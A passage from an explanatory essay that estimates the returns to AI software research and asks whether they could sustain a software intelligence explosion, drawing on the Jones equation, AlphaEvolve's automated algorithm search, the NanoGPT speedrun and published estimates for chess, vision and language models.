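An acceleration can turn into a slowdown if λ and β change. Suppose λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5 for the first five doublings, but β then rises to 0.7. The value of r drops from 1.2 to about 0.86, and each later doubling takes longer than the one before. All ten doublings together still take only about 8.7 periods, compared with ten under constant exponential growth. A temporary acceleration can therefore matter a good deal even if it never leads to infinite growth.

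The equation also has no ceiling. Forethought accepts that there must be one for a fixed amount of hardware, and that r would have to fall to zero there, but sees no good reason to expect it just above the level of the first systems that can do all AI research. Developers will probably train those systems with far more computation than a human brain performs between birth and adulthood, which suggests that much more efficient learning methods are possible. Walsh is less sure, and sees no reason to think either that human intelligence is near the limit or that the limit must be far above it.

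If the ceiling is close, the value of r hardly matters. With room for only three doublings, an r of 1.2 would save about a fifth of a period compared with an r of 1, even ignoring any slowdown near the ceiling. With room for thirty doublings, reaching the ceiling would take about 13 periods with an r of 1.2 and 30 with an r of 1.

The step from better software to more research is another weak point. Algorithmic efficiency usually refers to training a model, but the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on how much compute each one needs to run. Forethought estimates, with considerable uncertainty, that training efficiency and running efficiency have both been doubling about every six months. If training efficiency improved much faster than running efficiency, R would not keep up with A.

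Walsh raises the related objection that being good at a task is different from being good at improving how one learns it. By 2016, deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, had made computers much better at recognising speech, but better speech recognition had not improved deep learning itself. The objection is weaker against systems that can write training code and run experiments, though a model could still become much cheaper to run without contributing much more to research.

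The simple version of the equation also assumes that many weak researchers can replace a strong one. In Forethought's toy model, AI researchers become cheaper to run but never better at their work. Walsh, adapting an idea from the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, remarks that a faster-thinking dog is still unlikely to play chess. Similarly, a million copies of a mediocre researcher may never have the idea that one excellent researcher would have.

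Suppose that for this reason, doubling A increases useful research effort by only 74 per cent. Then even an r of 1.2 is not quite enough to sustain acceleration, and progress gradually slows. But AI systems may become better researchers as well as cheaper ones. If each doubling of A increased useful effort by 130 per cent, progress would accelerate even with an r of 0.85.

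## Searching for better algorithms

A software intelligence explosion would depend on algorithm search, which means proposing and testing changes to how developers build, train or run AI systems, and keeping the improvements. AI systems already do some of this without a person choosing each change. The best-documented example is Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, which tries thousands of changes to a program and keeps those that work. It has slightly sped up the training of Gemini, the family of models it runs on.

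### How an automated search works

To start a search, a person supplies a working program, marks the parts that AlphaEvolve may change, and writes an evaluator, a second program that scores any version of the first. The starting program can be very crude. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe a cycle that the system then repeats:

1. The system picks a program from a database of earlier versions, along with a few others that may contain useful ideas.
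2. It shows these programs and their scores to a language model and asks for an improvement.
3. The model proposes a change, usually by replacing particular lines of code.
4. The system makes the change and runs the evaluator on the new program.
5. If the new program does well, the system adds it to the database, where later cycles can pick it.

If the system always picked the highest-scoring program, every proposal would be a variation on one design, and the search would lose designs that start badly but could go further. AlphaEvolve therefore develops groups of programs separately. It also keeps programs that differ in ways other than their score, such as length and complexity, according to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026). Showing the model several programs at once lets it combine their ideas. *CodeEvolve* (2025), a similar open-source system,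 has a specific operation for this called crossover.

Most proposals fail, so AlphaEvolve runs new programs on small, easy tests first to save computing time. Only the promising ones go on to the full evaluation, which can take about 100 hours of computing time for a single program. AlphaEvolve also uses a fast model to produce many proposals and a slower, more capable model that occasionally produces a better one.

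Google DeepMind used the same basic cycle in an earlier system, FunSearch, introduced in 2023. FunSearch could change only one function (a self-contained piece of a program) of up to about 20 lines, while AlphaEvolve can change hundreds of lines across a whole file. Novikov and colleagues report that FunSearch needed millions of proposals where AlphaEvolve needs thousands, and that only AlphaEvolve benefits from larger language models. Each AlphaEvolve proposal comes from a larger model and may take far more computing to test, so the effort needed to find an improvement has not necessarily fallen a thousandfold. But the comparison shows that a search can improve by making better proposals as well as by making more of them.

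### What AlphaEvolve found

Multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers, makes up much of the calculation in a neural network. The method taught in schools takes 64 multiplications of individual numbers to multiply two four-by-four matrices. In 1969, Volker Strassen published a method that takes 49. AlphaEvolve found one that takes 48 when the entries are complex numbers, which include the square root of minus one.

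Methods with fewer than 49 multiplications already existed, but people could not apply them recursively. A recursive method treats a large matrix as a four-by-four grid of smaller matrices, divides each of those in the same way, and so on, so the saving grows with each level. For a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix, which has six levels, the new method needs about 12 per cent fewer multiplications than Strassen's. The saving in running time could be smaller, since a computer also has to add numbers and move them around.

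AlphaEvolve improved the best known method for 14 sizes of matrix, by between 1 and 5 per cent each. It did this indirectly, by improving a program that searches for such methods, and the changes that led to the new methods took 15 successive steps. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), which applies AlphaEvolve to many more problems, explains that this approach is useful because running a language model takes a lot of computation, but once the model has written a good search program, a computer can run that program many times with little computation.

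Novikov and colleagues also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open problems in mathematics. It matched the best known answer in about 75 per cent of cases and beat it in about 20 per cent. Some improvements were tiny. On a problem posed by Paul Erdős, it lowered the best known bound from 0.380926 to 0.380924. On the problem of how many equal spheres can touch a central one, it raised the record in eleven dimensions from 592 to 593. These results are what one would expect if people had already found most of the available improvement, or all of it where the best known answer is already optimal, though a tiny numerical gain may still contain an important mathematical idea.

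### Why a large gain became a small one

AlphaEvolve helped to speed up the training of Gemini, the model it uses, by improving a kernel that multiplies matrices. The kernel divides large matrices into tiles that a chip can process efficiently. Engineers had written a rule for choosing the tile size, and AlphaEvolve searched for a better one. It used half of a collection of real examples for the search and kept the other half to check that the new rule worked more generally. The kernel became 23 per cent faster on average, but Gemini's total training time fell by only 1 per cent.

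This is because training involves many other operations. If "23 per cent faster" means that the kernel does 1.23 times as much work per second, its running time fell by about 19 per cent. Since this cut total training time by 1 per cent, the kernel must have accounted for about 5 per cent of it. Even if AlphaEvolve had made the kernel infinitely fast, training would have taken only about 5 per cent less time. Halving the training time would take 69 successive savings of 1 per cent, and nearly all of them would have to come from other parts of the process.

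The saving in human work was much larger. The search took days, while Novikov and colleagues say the same optimisation had previously required several months of engineering. Google DeepMind's public announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), says "weeks" instead, though the reduction is large either way. For an intelligence explosion, the time saved may matter more than the 1 per cent, since engineers can move on to the next kernel much sooner. But there are only so many kernels, and the gain from each is limited.

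By 2026, other companies were reporting larger gains. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) says that the payments company Klarna doubled the training speed of one of its largest models, and that Schrödinger, which makes chemistry software, became able to train and run certain models about four times as fast. A likely reason is that Google's engineers had already spent far more time on Gemini's code. But Google DeepMind chose its most impressive examples, so they don't show what a typical search achieves.

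### What the best of many tries is worth

Suppose a company tries several independent ideas for improving a program and uses only the best. The gain from trying more ideas depends on how much they vary in quality, and above all on how common exceptional ideas are.

If the quality of ideas follows a normal distribution, the bell curve that roughly describes people's heights, exceptional ideas are very rare. About two-thirds of ideas lie within one standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, of the average. The best of 10 ideas will be about 1.5 standard deviations above average, and the best of 10,000 only about 3.9. The company has done a thousand times as much work to find an idea about two and a half times as far above average.

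Other quantities, such as the sizes of cities, have a heavy tail, meaning that extreme values are much more common. In a Pareto distribution, the standard example, the chance that an idea is better than some level x is proportional to x^(−α). Exceptional ideas are more common when α (alpha) is smaller. If α is 3, an idea that is twice as good is eight times as rare. Each tenfold increase in the number of tries then multiplies the value of the best find by 10^(1/α), or about 2.15, however many tries the company has already made.

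| Independent ideas tried | Expected best, normal distribution (standard deviations above average) | Expected best, Pareto distribution with α = 3 (scaled to start at 1.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 3.3 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 7.1 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 | 15 |

The economist Samuel Kortum's *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change* (1997) uses this idea to explain technological progress. In his model, researchers draw new techniques at random, and producers use the best one so far. Whatever the distribution, the thousandth draw has a one in a thousand chance of beating all the earlier ones, so a fixed number of researchers will break the record less and less often. If research effort grows at a steady rate, records can keep arriving at a steady pace. With a Pareto tail, each record also raises productivity by the same percentage on average, so steady growth in research leads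 to steady growth in productivity. With a normal distribution, the improvements would get smaller and productivity growth would slow.

Kortum's result also gives a value for the returns to research, r. Doubling the total number of draws multiplies the best find by 2^(1/α), so r is 1/α. With an α of 3, r is about 0.33, far below the threshold of one. r exceeds one only if α is below one, and the tail would then be so heavy that the average quality of an idea would be infinite. Independent draws from a fixed pool of ideas therefore seem unlikely to sustain a software intelligence explosion, even if AI systems can make an enormous number of them.

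Better AI can also improve the pool of ideas. Suppose the quality of ideas is normally distributed, and a new model's ideas have the same spread as the old one's but are one standard deviation better on average. The best of 10 ideas from the new model is then about as good as the best of 100 from the old one, and the best of 1,000 is about as good as the old model's best of 50,000. The longer a search has gone on, the more extra tries it takes to make up for a worse model, which supports Ord's view of a labour explosion as a lower bound.

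There is some direct evidence that the quality of ideas matters. When Novikov and colleagues gave AlphaEvolve only a small language model, it did worse at finding ways to multiply matrices. *Scientific Algorithm Discovery by Augmenting AlphaEvolve with Deep Research* (2025) finds that a shortage of good ideas can limit this kind of search in broader areas of science. Its system, DeepEvolve, researches the problem before writing code, and it improved on the original algorithms more than a search without this step did.

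### When each find builds on the last

The calculation so far assumes that every idea starts from the same program. But researchers usually start from the best version they have, as AlphaEvolve does for much of its search, and this can make an enormous difference.

Suppose each proposed change alters a program's speed by a random percentage, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of one percentage point. If the company tries 10,000 changes to the original program and keeps the best, the program becomes about 4 per cent faster. If it instead splits the 10,000 changes into 100 rounds of 100 and starts each round from the winner of the last, each round makes the program about 2.5 per cent faster. After 100 rounds, the program is about twelve times as fast.

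This works so well because the example assumes that good changes never get harder to find. If the spread of the proposals instead shrinks by a tenth after every round, later changes make less and less difference. The program then ends up only about 28 per cent faster, and further rounds will add almost nothing. Building on earlier finds still beats 10,000 tries from the same starting point, but most of its advantage is lost.

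In the Jones equation, β measures the strength of fishing-out. If the spread never shrank, β would be zero, so a constant amount of effort would produce steady exponential growth, and any extra effort from AI would make growth accelerate. If the spread shrinks as the program improves, β is above zero, and if it shrinks as it did in the last example, the program approaches a ceiling. Estimating r for algorithm search therefore largely means estimating how quickly the supply of worthwhile changes shrinks.

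Novikov and colleagues tested how much AlphaEvolve benefits from building on its earlier discoveries by comparing it with a version that always gave the language model the same initial program. That version did clearly worse, both at finding algorithms for matrix multiplication and at the problem of how many equal spheres can touch another without overlapping. In some of the mathematical searches, AlphaEvolve first produced search programs that made large gains from a poor starting point, then others that were better at fine adjustments to a nearly optimal answer. The later steps were necessary to break records, but less improvement was possible by then.

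By 2026, some systems had begun to improve the search process itself. People designed AlphaEvolve's cycle, and the language model only proposes changes within it. *AgentDiscover* (2026) describes an AI agent that runs the search itself, while an evaluator still scores the results. The system periodically clears the agent's working record, which saves money and helps the agent find new ideas. In another system, Meta-Harness, an agent improves a harness, the software around a model that gives it instructions and tools. The agent reads every earlier version of the harness with its scores and decides what to change next.

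A different approach is to change the model during the search. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) contrasts AlphaEvolve, which keeps its language models fixed, with TTT-Discover, which adjusts a model's internal numbers to suit one problem. If such methods work well, proposals could improve during a search, which would offset some of the fishing-out. But a model that adapts to one problem may not get better at the next, so these methods may not make the AI a better researcher in general.

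All of these systems need some way to score their results, and so did the Claude agents that designed their own experiments. Novikov and colleagues acknowledge that relying on an automatic evaluator rules out problems that require manual experiments.

### Ceilings and proven limits

A search can also stop because nothing better exists. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a kernel that uses half its chip's capacity. Three 23 per cent gains like AlphaEvolve's would bring it to about 93 per cent, and a fourth would be impossible. Programmers could still reduce how much calculation the kernel has to do, but that may have a limit too.

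For a few problems, mathematicians have proved limits that no algorithm can beat, however intelligent its designer. Suppose a computer has to put five names in alphabetical order by comparing two at a time. There are 120 possible orders. Each comparison has two possible outcomes, so six comparisons can distinguish at most 64 orders, and a method that always works needs at least seven. Strassen's method multiplies two-by-two matrices with seven multiplications, and mathematicians later proved that six are not enough.

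Most problems have no such proof. Nobody knows the minimum number of multiplications needed to multiply two three-by-three matrices. The record is 23, which AlphaEvolve matched but did not beat. There may be no better method, or there may be one that neither people nor AlphaEvolve have found. A stalled search looks the same in both cases, so the lack of progress is weak evidence of a ceiling.

Some writers have tried to derive a more general limit from computational complexity theory, which studies how fast the work of solving a problem grows with the problem's size. The technologist Ramez Naam argued that designing intelligence is probably one of many tasks whose difficulty grows faster than their size. In one version of his argument, an entity with an intelligence of 1 can create one with an intelligence of 2, and the difficulty of designing an entity rises with the square of its intelligence.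 The new entity can do twice as much work as its creator, so in the same time it can design a successor with an intelligence of about 2.8. The next reaches about 3.4, and the series never gets past 4.

This limit comes partly from assuming that each generation has the same amount of time and hardware and designs its successor from scratch. In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, the writer Gwern Branwen objects to the assumption of fixed resources, since a capable AI could obtain more computers or work for longer. He also argues that one can infer much less about practical tasks from complexity theory than Naam supposes.

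Many of the theory's results concern the hardest possible cases and perfect answers. For example, every known method for finding the shortest route that visits every city on a list can take impossibly long in the worst case. Yet people have found the shortest route through one set of 85,900 cities. By 2007, they had found a route through about 1.9 million cities that was within 0.05 per cent of the shortest possible length, which is close enough for most users. Even the limit on sorting applies only to methods that compare items with each other. A computer sorting whole numbers from 1 to 100 can instead count how many times each number occurs.

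The theory also ignores how fast a program runs on a particular machine. Careful programming and specialised chips can make a program many times faster without changing how its work grows with the size of the problem. Gwern is right that hard worst cases don't put a useful limit on these gains, but he doesn't show that they are easy to find or that r is above one. He himself notes that the last fraction of a per cent can take "truly enormous amounts of computation", which is an extreme case of diminishing returns.

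Some kinds of software have improved slowly, including compilers, which translate programs into instructions that a chip can carry out. According to figures in *Why AI may not foom*, an essay on the blog LessWrong, compiler research from around 1970 to 2001 made typical programs that work with whole numbers 3.3 times faster and those that work with decimals 8.1 times faster, or about 4 and 7 per cent a year. The essay suggests that progress was slow because compilers have to deal with very varied programs, so a trick that helps one may do nothing for most of the others. Training methods have improved much faster since GPT-2, so the rate of progress in one kind of software is a poor guide to the rate in another.

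### Progress on one small task

The most direct way to measure diminishing returns would be to keep improving one program and record the effort behind each gain. The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest that began in 2024, comes fairly close. Entrants compete to train a small language model to a fixed score at text prediction in the least time, using eight Nvidia H100 chips. Training took 45 minutes with the starting program in May 2024 and about three minutes with the record holder in January 2025, a fifteenfold improvement in under eight months. Over the next eight months, the record fell only to about two and a half minutes.

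This looks like fishing-out, but entrants did not log how many hours they worked between records. If fewer people took part in 2025, progress per hour of work might have fallen much less than progress per month. People may instead have been trying more ideas than before, and progress per hour may have fallen even further.

Zhao and colleagues used the contest to test AI agents in *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025). They gave an agent the program behind one record and asked it to reproduce the next improvement, sometimes with detailed hints about what had worked. The models of the time struggled even with the hints, and a system that can't turn a good idea into working code gains little from being able to run many experiments.

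Anthropic's results suggest that models have since become much better at this sort of work. The company gives each model it releases the same code for training a small AI system and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. The model rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. Anthropic reports that the average speedup was about 3 times for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 and about 52 times for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. A skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to make the code 4 times faster.

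Measured in doublings, the models' result rose from about 1.6 to 5.7 in eleven months, while the human result was two. The gains a person could find in a working day were evidently only a small part of those available. Someone who had only watched people work on this code, and saw their progress slow after a few hours, might have concluded that little improvement remained.

The series can't show whether returns to effort diminished, though. Every model started from the same original code, so Anthropic was comparing different models rather than the early and late stages of one search. The published figures also omit how many attempts each model made and how much compute it used. To measure the returns, Anthropic could give one model one hour, then two, four and eight, and report how much faster the code became each time. If each doubling of time brought a smaller percentage gain in speed,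 returns would be falling for that model, even though the next model might do far better.

A 52-fold gain also requires inefficient code to begin with. If Claude had only made better use of the chip, without reducing the amount of calculation, the original code could have used at most 2 per cent of the chip's capacity. AI companies have strong financial reasons not to leave so much unused when they train their largest models. The kernel that AlphaEvolve sped up by 23 per cent is probably a better guide to the gains still available in that training, because experts had already worked on it.

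Methods developed on small tasks can still work at a larger scale. One of the early NanoGPT records came from Muon, a new procedure for adjusting a network's weights during training. The Chinese company Moonshot AI later used a modified version to train Kimi K2, a very large model. But researchers can test ideas far more often in a contest with three-minute runs than a company can in full-size training, so the pace of progress in these contests is weak evidence of how quickly the largest models will improve.

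Automated searches that rely on small tests may also miss some of the most valuable ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that methods for pretraining, the main stage in which a model learns from text, have become about 1.5 times as efficient each year at small scale and about 2.5 times as efficient at the scale of leading models. Methods whose advantage grows with model size could explain part of that difference. In a small test, such a method might make no difference or slow training down, and an automated search would discard it.

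## What past progress shows about returns to research

The NanoGPT contest recorded every improvement but not the work behind it. To estimate the returns to research, r, one needs to know how many times algorithmic efficiency and research effort have each doubled over the same period. Several researchers have collected such figures for chess programs, image recognition, language models and other software. Most of their central estimates of r lie between 0.8 and 2. If AI systems did all the research on a fixed stock of chips, progress would slow at the bottom of that range and accelerate at the top.

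### Dividing progress by effort

In the Jones equation, efficiency can grow at a steady rate only if R^λ rises as fast as A^β. If g_A is the growth rate of efficiency and g_R the growth rate of research effort, then λ times g_R must equal β times g_A, so:

r = λ/β = g_A / g_R

For a field that has grown steadily, two growth rates are therefore enough to find r, and nobody has to know λ or β.

Tadepalli puts the growth rate of AI software efficiency, g_A, at 0.92 log points a year and that of research effort, g_R, at 0.86. A growth rate in log points is the natural logarithm of the yearly growth factor, so efficiency multiplies by about 2.5 each year and effort by about 2.4. That is 1.33 doublings of efficiency for 1.24 doublings of effort. Dividing efficiency growth by effort growth, in either log points or doublings, gives an r of 1.07, just above the threshold.

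Neither growth rate is known precisely. Tadepalli drew both at random 200,000 times from ranges meant to span the published evidence. In 95 per cent of the draws r was between 0.45 and 2.52, and in 56 per cent it was above one. If AI did all the research and no work was duplicated, each doubling would take about 2.3 times as long as the one before with r at 0.45, and about a third less time with r at 2.52.

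The division also gives the wrong answer if growth has not been steady. If companies stopped adding researchers, efficiency would keep rising, ever more slowly, while the growth rate of effort would be zero, so the ratio would be infinite whatever the true returns were. A burst of hiring lowers the ratio, because effort jumps before progress catches up. Leading AI companies have hired very quickly since late 2022, so their ratio could be too low.

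### The published estimates

The best data come from Stockfish, an open-source chess program whose developers test proposed changes before adopting them. In *Estimating Idea Production*, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) measured research effort by the number of these tests. They measured progress by how much extra computing time would have produced the same gain in playing strength. Dividing the growth rates would have given too high a figure here, so they fitted a statistical model that allows for random variation and sudden jumps, such as the one in 2020 when Stockfish's developers introduced neural networks. They estimate that r is 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. If the errors follow a bell curve, there is roughly a one in eight chance that the true value is above one.

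Erdil and colleagues had only one average rate of progress for each of four other kinds of software, and they measured effort by the number of people publishing relevant research. They started with a broad range of possible values for r and gave more weight to those that fitted the data. Because they had only one number to fit for each kind of software, their estimates depend a good deal on the starting range. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, which summarises this work, therefore puts the most weight on chess.

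In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) applied the same method to language models and image recognition, measuring effort by the number of published papers. Their highest estimate was 1.89, for language models. Tadepalli also lists an estimate of 1.2 by Davidson and Houlden (2025), based on computer vision data.

Forethought took a rougher approach. It started from the results of Erdil and colleagues and added an estimate for algorithms in general. On large problems, the median type of algorithm improved by about 28 per cent a year, while the number of American programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7 per cent a year, which suggests an r of about 4. But most programmers don't look for faster algorithms, and Forethought treated this figure with caution. It then argued that r could be up to twice as high because developers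 also improve models after the main training stage, and perhaps up to twice as high again because the efficiency figures leave out new abilities. Its best guess was between 1 and 4.

These factors of two are judgements rather than measurements. They may also leave out some of the work behind the progress. If the progress includes better ways to adjust a trained model, the research effort has to include the people who found them.

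| Source | Software | Measure of research effort | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Chess program | Tests of proposed changes | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Image recognition | Authors | 1.4 | 0.82–2.42 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | Authors | 1.6 | 0.46–3.67 |
| Erdil and colleagues | SAT solvers (which check whether logical conditions can all hold) | Authors | 3.5 | 1.28–6.90 |
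| Erdil and colleagues | Linear programming (finding the best use of limited resources) | Authors | 1.1 | 0.25–3.10 |
| Forethought | Several fields, adjusted by judgement | Mixed | none given | 1–4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | not stated by Tadepalli | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | Papers | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Image recognition | Papers | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
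| Tadepalli | Mainly language models | Staff at leading companies | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

All of these central estimates are well above the value for the American economy as a whole, which is 0.32 in Bloom and colleagues' work and about 0.25 in Epoch AI's replication. So the evidence from farms and hospitals probably understates the returns to software research.

The agreement between the estimates in the table is less impressive than it looks, because they share data. Erdil and colleagues based their vision result on an estimate that the compute needed to train an image recognition system to a fixed standard halves every nine months. The same estimate is a large part of Forethought's case and contributes to Tadepalli's figure, so an error in it would change several rows of the table.

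Much of the table also measures the wrong kind of efficiency, since the threshold depends on how much compute a company needs to run AI researchers. The image recognition figures measure the compute needed for training, and the reinforcement learning figures measure how much experience a system needs to learn. Either can fall without reducing the compute needed to run a trained model.

### How fast algorithms have improved

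Published estimates of algorithmic efficiency gains in language models range from about 3 to 10 times a year. With research effort growing at 0.86 log points a year, those rates imply an r between 1.3 and 2.7.

The lower figure comes from studies of training. According to the study Tadepalli uses, which covers 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, the compute needed to train a model to a given level of performance halved every 8.4 months, a gain of about 2.7 times a year. The 95 per cent interval for the halving time is 4.5 to 14.3 months, which corresponds to yearly gains of about 6.3 to 1.8 times.

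The higher figure comes from an informal analysis, cited by Forethought, in which the price of running a language model of fixed ability halved every 3.6 months from November 2021, a fall of about tenfold a year. But prices can fall without better algorithms, because chips get cheaper or sellers accept lower profits. Forethought's doubling time of six months is a compromise between the two figures, although they measure different things.

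Gundlach and colleagues, whose work supplies half the weight in Tadepalli's estimate, tried to separate the causes. They tracked the price of reaching a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science questions with models that anyone can download and run. After removing the effect of better hardware, they found that the price fell by a factor of about 3.2 a year, with a 90 per cent interval from 1.5 to 6.8. This is the closest available measure of what the threshold requires, though it covers few models and only April 2024 to November 2025.

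Even this figure may include gains that would stop with a fixed stock of chips. Developers can make a small model more capable by training it for longer than usual or on the outputs of a larger model. They then save compute every time someone runs it. By one estimate that Tadepalli cites, cutting the compute for running a model by a factor of ten this way takes 10 to 100 times as much compute in training. Some of the fall in the compute needed to run models therefore comes from larger training runs, and a company whose compute had stopped growing could not keep making those runs larger.

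The rate of progress also depends on the task. Forethought reports OpenAI's estimates that training efficiency doubled every 16 months for image recognition, every 4 to 6 months for translation, and every 25 days for the video game Dota. Doubling every 25 days for a year would multiply efficiency by about 25,000, so that rate can only describe a short burst. Among algorithms in general, nearly half the types saw basically no improvement over several decades. Researchers tend to collect data on fields that are making progress, which could make software progress look faster and more regular than it is.

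### Progress that comes with scale

An improvement can save a different share of compute in large models than in small ones. Cunningham and colleagues cite gains of about 1.5 times a year for small models and 2.5 times a year for models at the scale of the leading ones.

Tadepalli describes a second study by Gundlach and colleagues that examined why. They retrained older kinds of model with and without particular innovations, then extrapolated the results to the amount of compute that leading models use. They could account for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Changes whose benefit grows with scale contributed a factor of about 2,700, and all other changes together contributed a factor of 2.6, or about 9 per cent a year. A few innovations produced most of the gain, above all the switch to the transformer, the architecture that today's language models use.

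This makes it hard to say how much of the progress came from research. Suppose a new architecture halves the compute needed to train a small model, and its advantage doubles with every hundredfold increase in compute. If a company adopts it and then scales up its compute ten-thousandfold, the saving grows from twofold to eightfold, even if its researchers find nothing new. Anyone who divides the total gain by the growth in staff will credit the researchers with the full eightfold saving.

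The estimate of r, the returns to research, depends heavily on how fast efficiency grows. If research effort grows by 0.86 log points a year, r is 1.07 when efficiency grows 2.5-fold a year, 0.47 when it grows 1.5-fold, and only 0.10 when it grows 9 per cent. So a company that stopped adding compute might find that its returns had been far below one.

That would probably be too pessimistic. A company with a fixed stock of chips could still use them all and look for methods that work at that scale. But the methods it had already found would no longer become more useful as compute grew. Forethought also points out that researchers have so far been able to pick the easiest ideas at each new scale of compute, which they could do only once at a fixed scale. For these reasons, and because experiments need compute, Forethought lowered its range for r from 1–4 to about 0.5–2. The size of that reduction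 is a guess, but the direction seems right.

If so few innovations produced most of the gain, the average rate of progress is also a weak guide to the future. Only one advance as large as the transformer appeared between 2012 and 2023. Another may come next year or not for twenty years, and eleven years of data are too little to show which is more likely.

### How fast research effort has grown

Research effort is also hard to measure. OpenAI's staff has grown by about 2.3 times a year since November 2022, and Tadepalli cites about 2.4 times a year for leading AI companies in general. But research and engineering staff across the AI sector have grown by only about 23 per cent a year.

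Which measure of research effort to use depends on whose work led to the improvements. Erdil and colleagues describe this problem in chess, where one could count only the people who work on the leading programs or everyone in the world who studies game-playing software. The narrow group usually grows faster when a field is new, because it starts from almost nothing. Bloom and colleagues gave up on measuring research into cheaper lighting because they could not find a data series that covered all the work that affects the price of light, which includes work on electric generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs.

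AI companies borrow ideas too. Ho and Whitfill's example is the residual connection, a shortcut that lets information skip over part of a network. Computer vision research inspired its use in language models, but a count of papers on language leaves that research out. University research has probably grown more slowly than research at companies, so including it would lower the growth rate of effort and raise r. But ideas from outside may be less useful to companies because nobody has tried them on very large models.

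Leaving out compute has the opposite effect. Researchers use it to run experiments, and it has grown faster than staff. Ho and Whitfill estimate that OpenAI's spending on compute grew by about 3.7 times a year. They gave compute a weight of two-thirds because it seems to make up about two-thirds of research spending, on the reasoning that a company would move money from salaries to chips, or the other way round, until an extra dollar achieved the same in either. The combined growth rate is:

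(0.67 × 1.3) + (0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 1.15 log points a year

Ho and Whitfill used a growth rate of 1.1 for efficiency. Dividing this by the growth in staff alone would give an r of 1.29, while dividing it by the growth in staff and compute gives 0.96. The two calculations lead to opposite conclusions because the first attributes progress from additional compute to additional staff. Leaving out any input that grows faster than the others inflates r.

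| What counts as research effort | Growth a year | r, if efficiency grows at 0.92 log points a year |
|---|---|---|
| Research and engineering staff across the AI sector | 1.23 times | 4.4 |
| Staff at leading companies | 2.4 times | 1.07 |
| Staff and experimental compute at leading companies | 3.2 times | 0.80 |

Even an r above one in the bottom row would not be enough for a software intelligence explosion, because compute would stop growing. Ho and Whitfill calculate that if the weights stayed the same, only about a third of r would remain, which would bring all their central estimates below one.

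Headcount can mismeasure research effort in other ways too. New staff may be less productive than earlier hires, in which case effort has grown more slowly than headcount and r is higher than it looks. AI tools have the opposite effect, because headcount leaves out the work they do and so makes r look too high. Tadepalli assumes that AI supplied only a small share of research effort in the period behind the estimate, which is reasonable for most of that period. But by 2026 Claude was writing most of Anthropic's code, so headcount would miss a growing part of the effort.

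Tadepalli's numerator and denominator also cover different periods. Half of the numerator comes from data that mostly predate 2023, while the denominator is staff growth since late 2022. If research staff grew more slowly in the earlier years, dividing by the later growth rate overstates the effort behind that progress.

### Why rising budgets and flat test scores prove little

AI companies spend more on each new model, yet scores on MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, rise by less and less. This pattern doesn't necessarily mean that research has reached strongly diminishing returns.

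Test scores cannot exceed 100 per cent, so gains can shrink even when progress is steady by another measure. Suppose that with each doubling of spending, a model's score rises from 60 per cent to 80, then 90, then 95. The gains fall from 20 points to 10 and then 5, but the share of wrong answers halves each time, from 40 per cent to 20, 10 and 5. When scores are near 100 per cent, a test also has few questions left that can distinguish a good model from a better one.

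Erdil and colleagues suggest using a measure of progress in the Jones equation that should eventually grow exponentially if research effort does. A percentage score doesn't qualify because it can't grow exponentially for long. They followed this rule when they converted Stockfish's playing strength into equivalent computing time instead of using its chess rating directly.

Rising spending doesn't determine r either. If spending quadruples, r is 0.5 when efficiency doubles and 1.5 when efficiency rises eightfold. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, and a company would have to keep spending more to maintain its pace. Spending is also a poor measure of effort when companies compete for the same researchers, because some of the extra money only raises salaries.

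So this argument supports the claim that β is above zero, which hardly anyone disputes. It says nothing about whether r is below one.

### What the historical record cannot separate

Even if better data of the same kind gave an exact value of r, that would not be enough to tell how fast a takeoff would be. Dividing the growth rates gives only the ratio of λ to β, not the value of either. For example, r is about 1.07 if λ is 1 and β is 0.93, and also if λ is 0.5 and β is 0.47. In both cases, steady growth in effort leads to the same steady growth in efficiency. But if effort suddenly rose tenfold, as it might when AI systems take over research, progress would at once become ten times as fast in the first case and about three times as fast in the second.

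Some attempts to estimate λ separately have produced values above one, which would mean that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles progress. Ho and Whitfill call this unrealistic and attribute it to a shortage of data. Studies of the wider economy, which Erdil and colleagues summarise, instead find a fairly strong stepping-on-toes effect.

The contributions of researchers and compute are hard to separate because both have grown quickly at the same time. By Ho and Whitfill's figures, if researchers account for all the progress, each doubling of their number has brought 1.29 doublings of efficiency. If compute accounts for all of it, each doubling of compute has brought about 0.85 doublings. The historical growth rates fit both accounts equally well. With a fixed stock of chips, the first account implies an explosion, while the second implies that software progress keeps slowing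 down.

Erdil and colleagues found that often no measure of research effort predicts software progress better, to a statistically significant degree, than a model in which effort makes no difference (λ = 0). Research obviously affects software, so the likelier explanation is that effort and efficiency have both risen fairly smoothly, and almost any smooth upward trend can account for another.

The equation also may not hold for growth as fast as an intelligence explosion. Economists designed it for economies whose research and productivity grow by a few per cent a year. In an intelligence explosion, research effort could multiply by a thousand within a few years, and no historical data cover growth that fast. Ho and Whitfill note that the equation allows almost instantaneous software progress if enough researchers join at once, even though experiments take time and some discoveries have to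 come before others.

### Proposals for experiments

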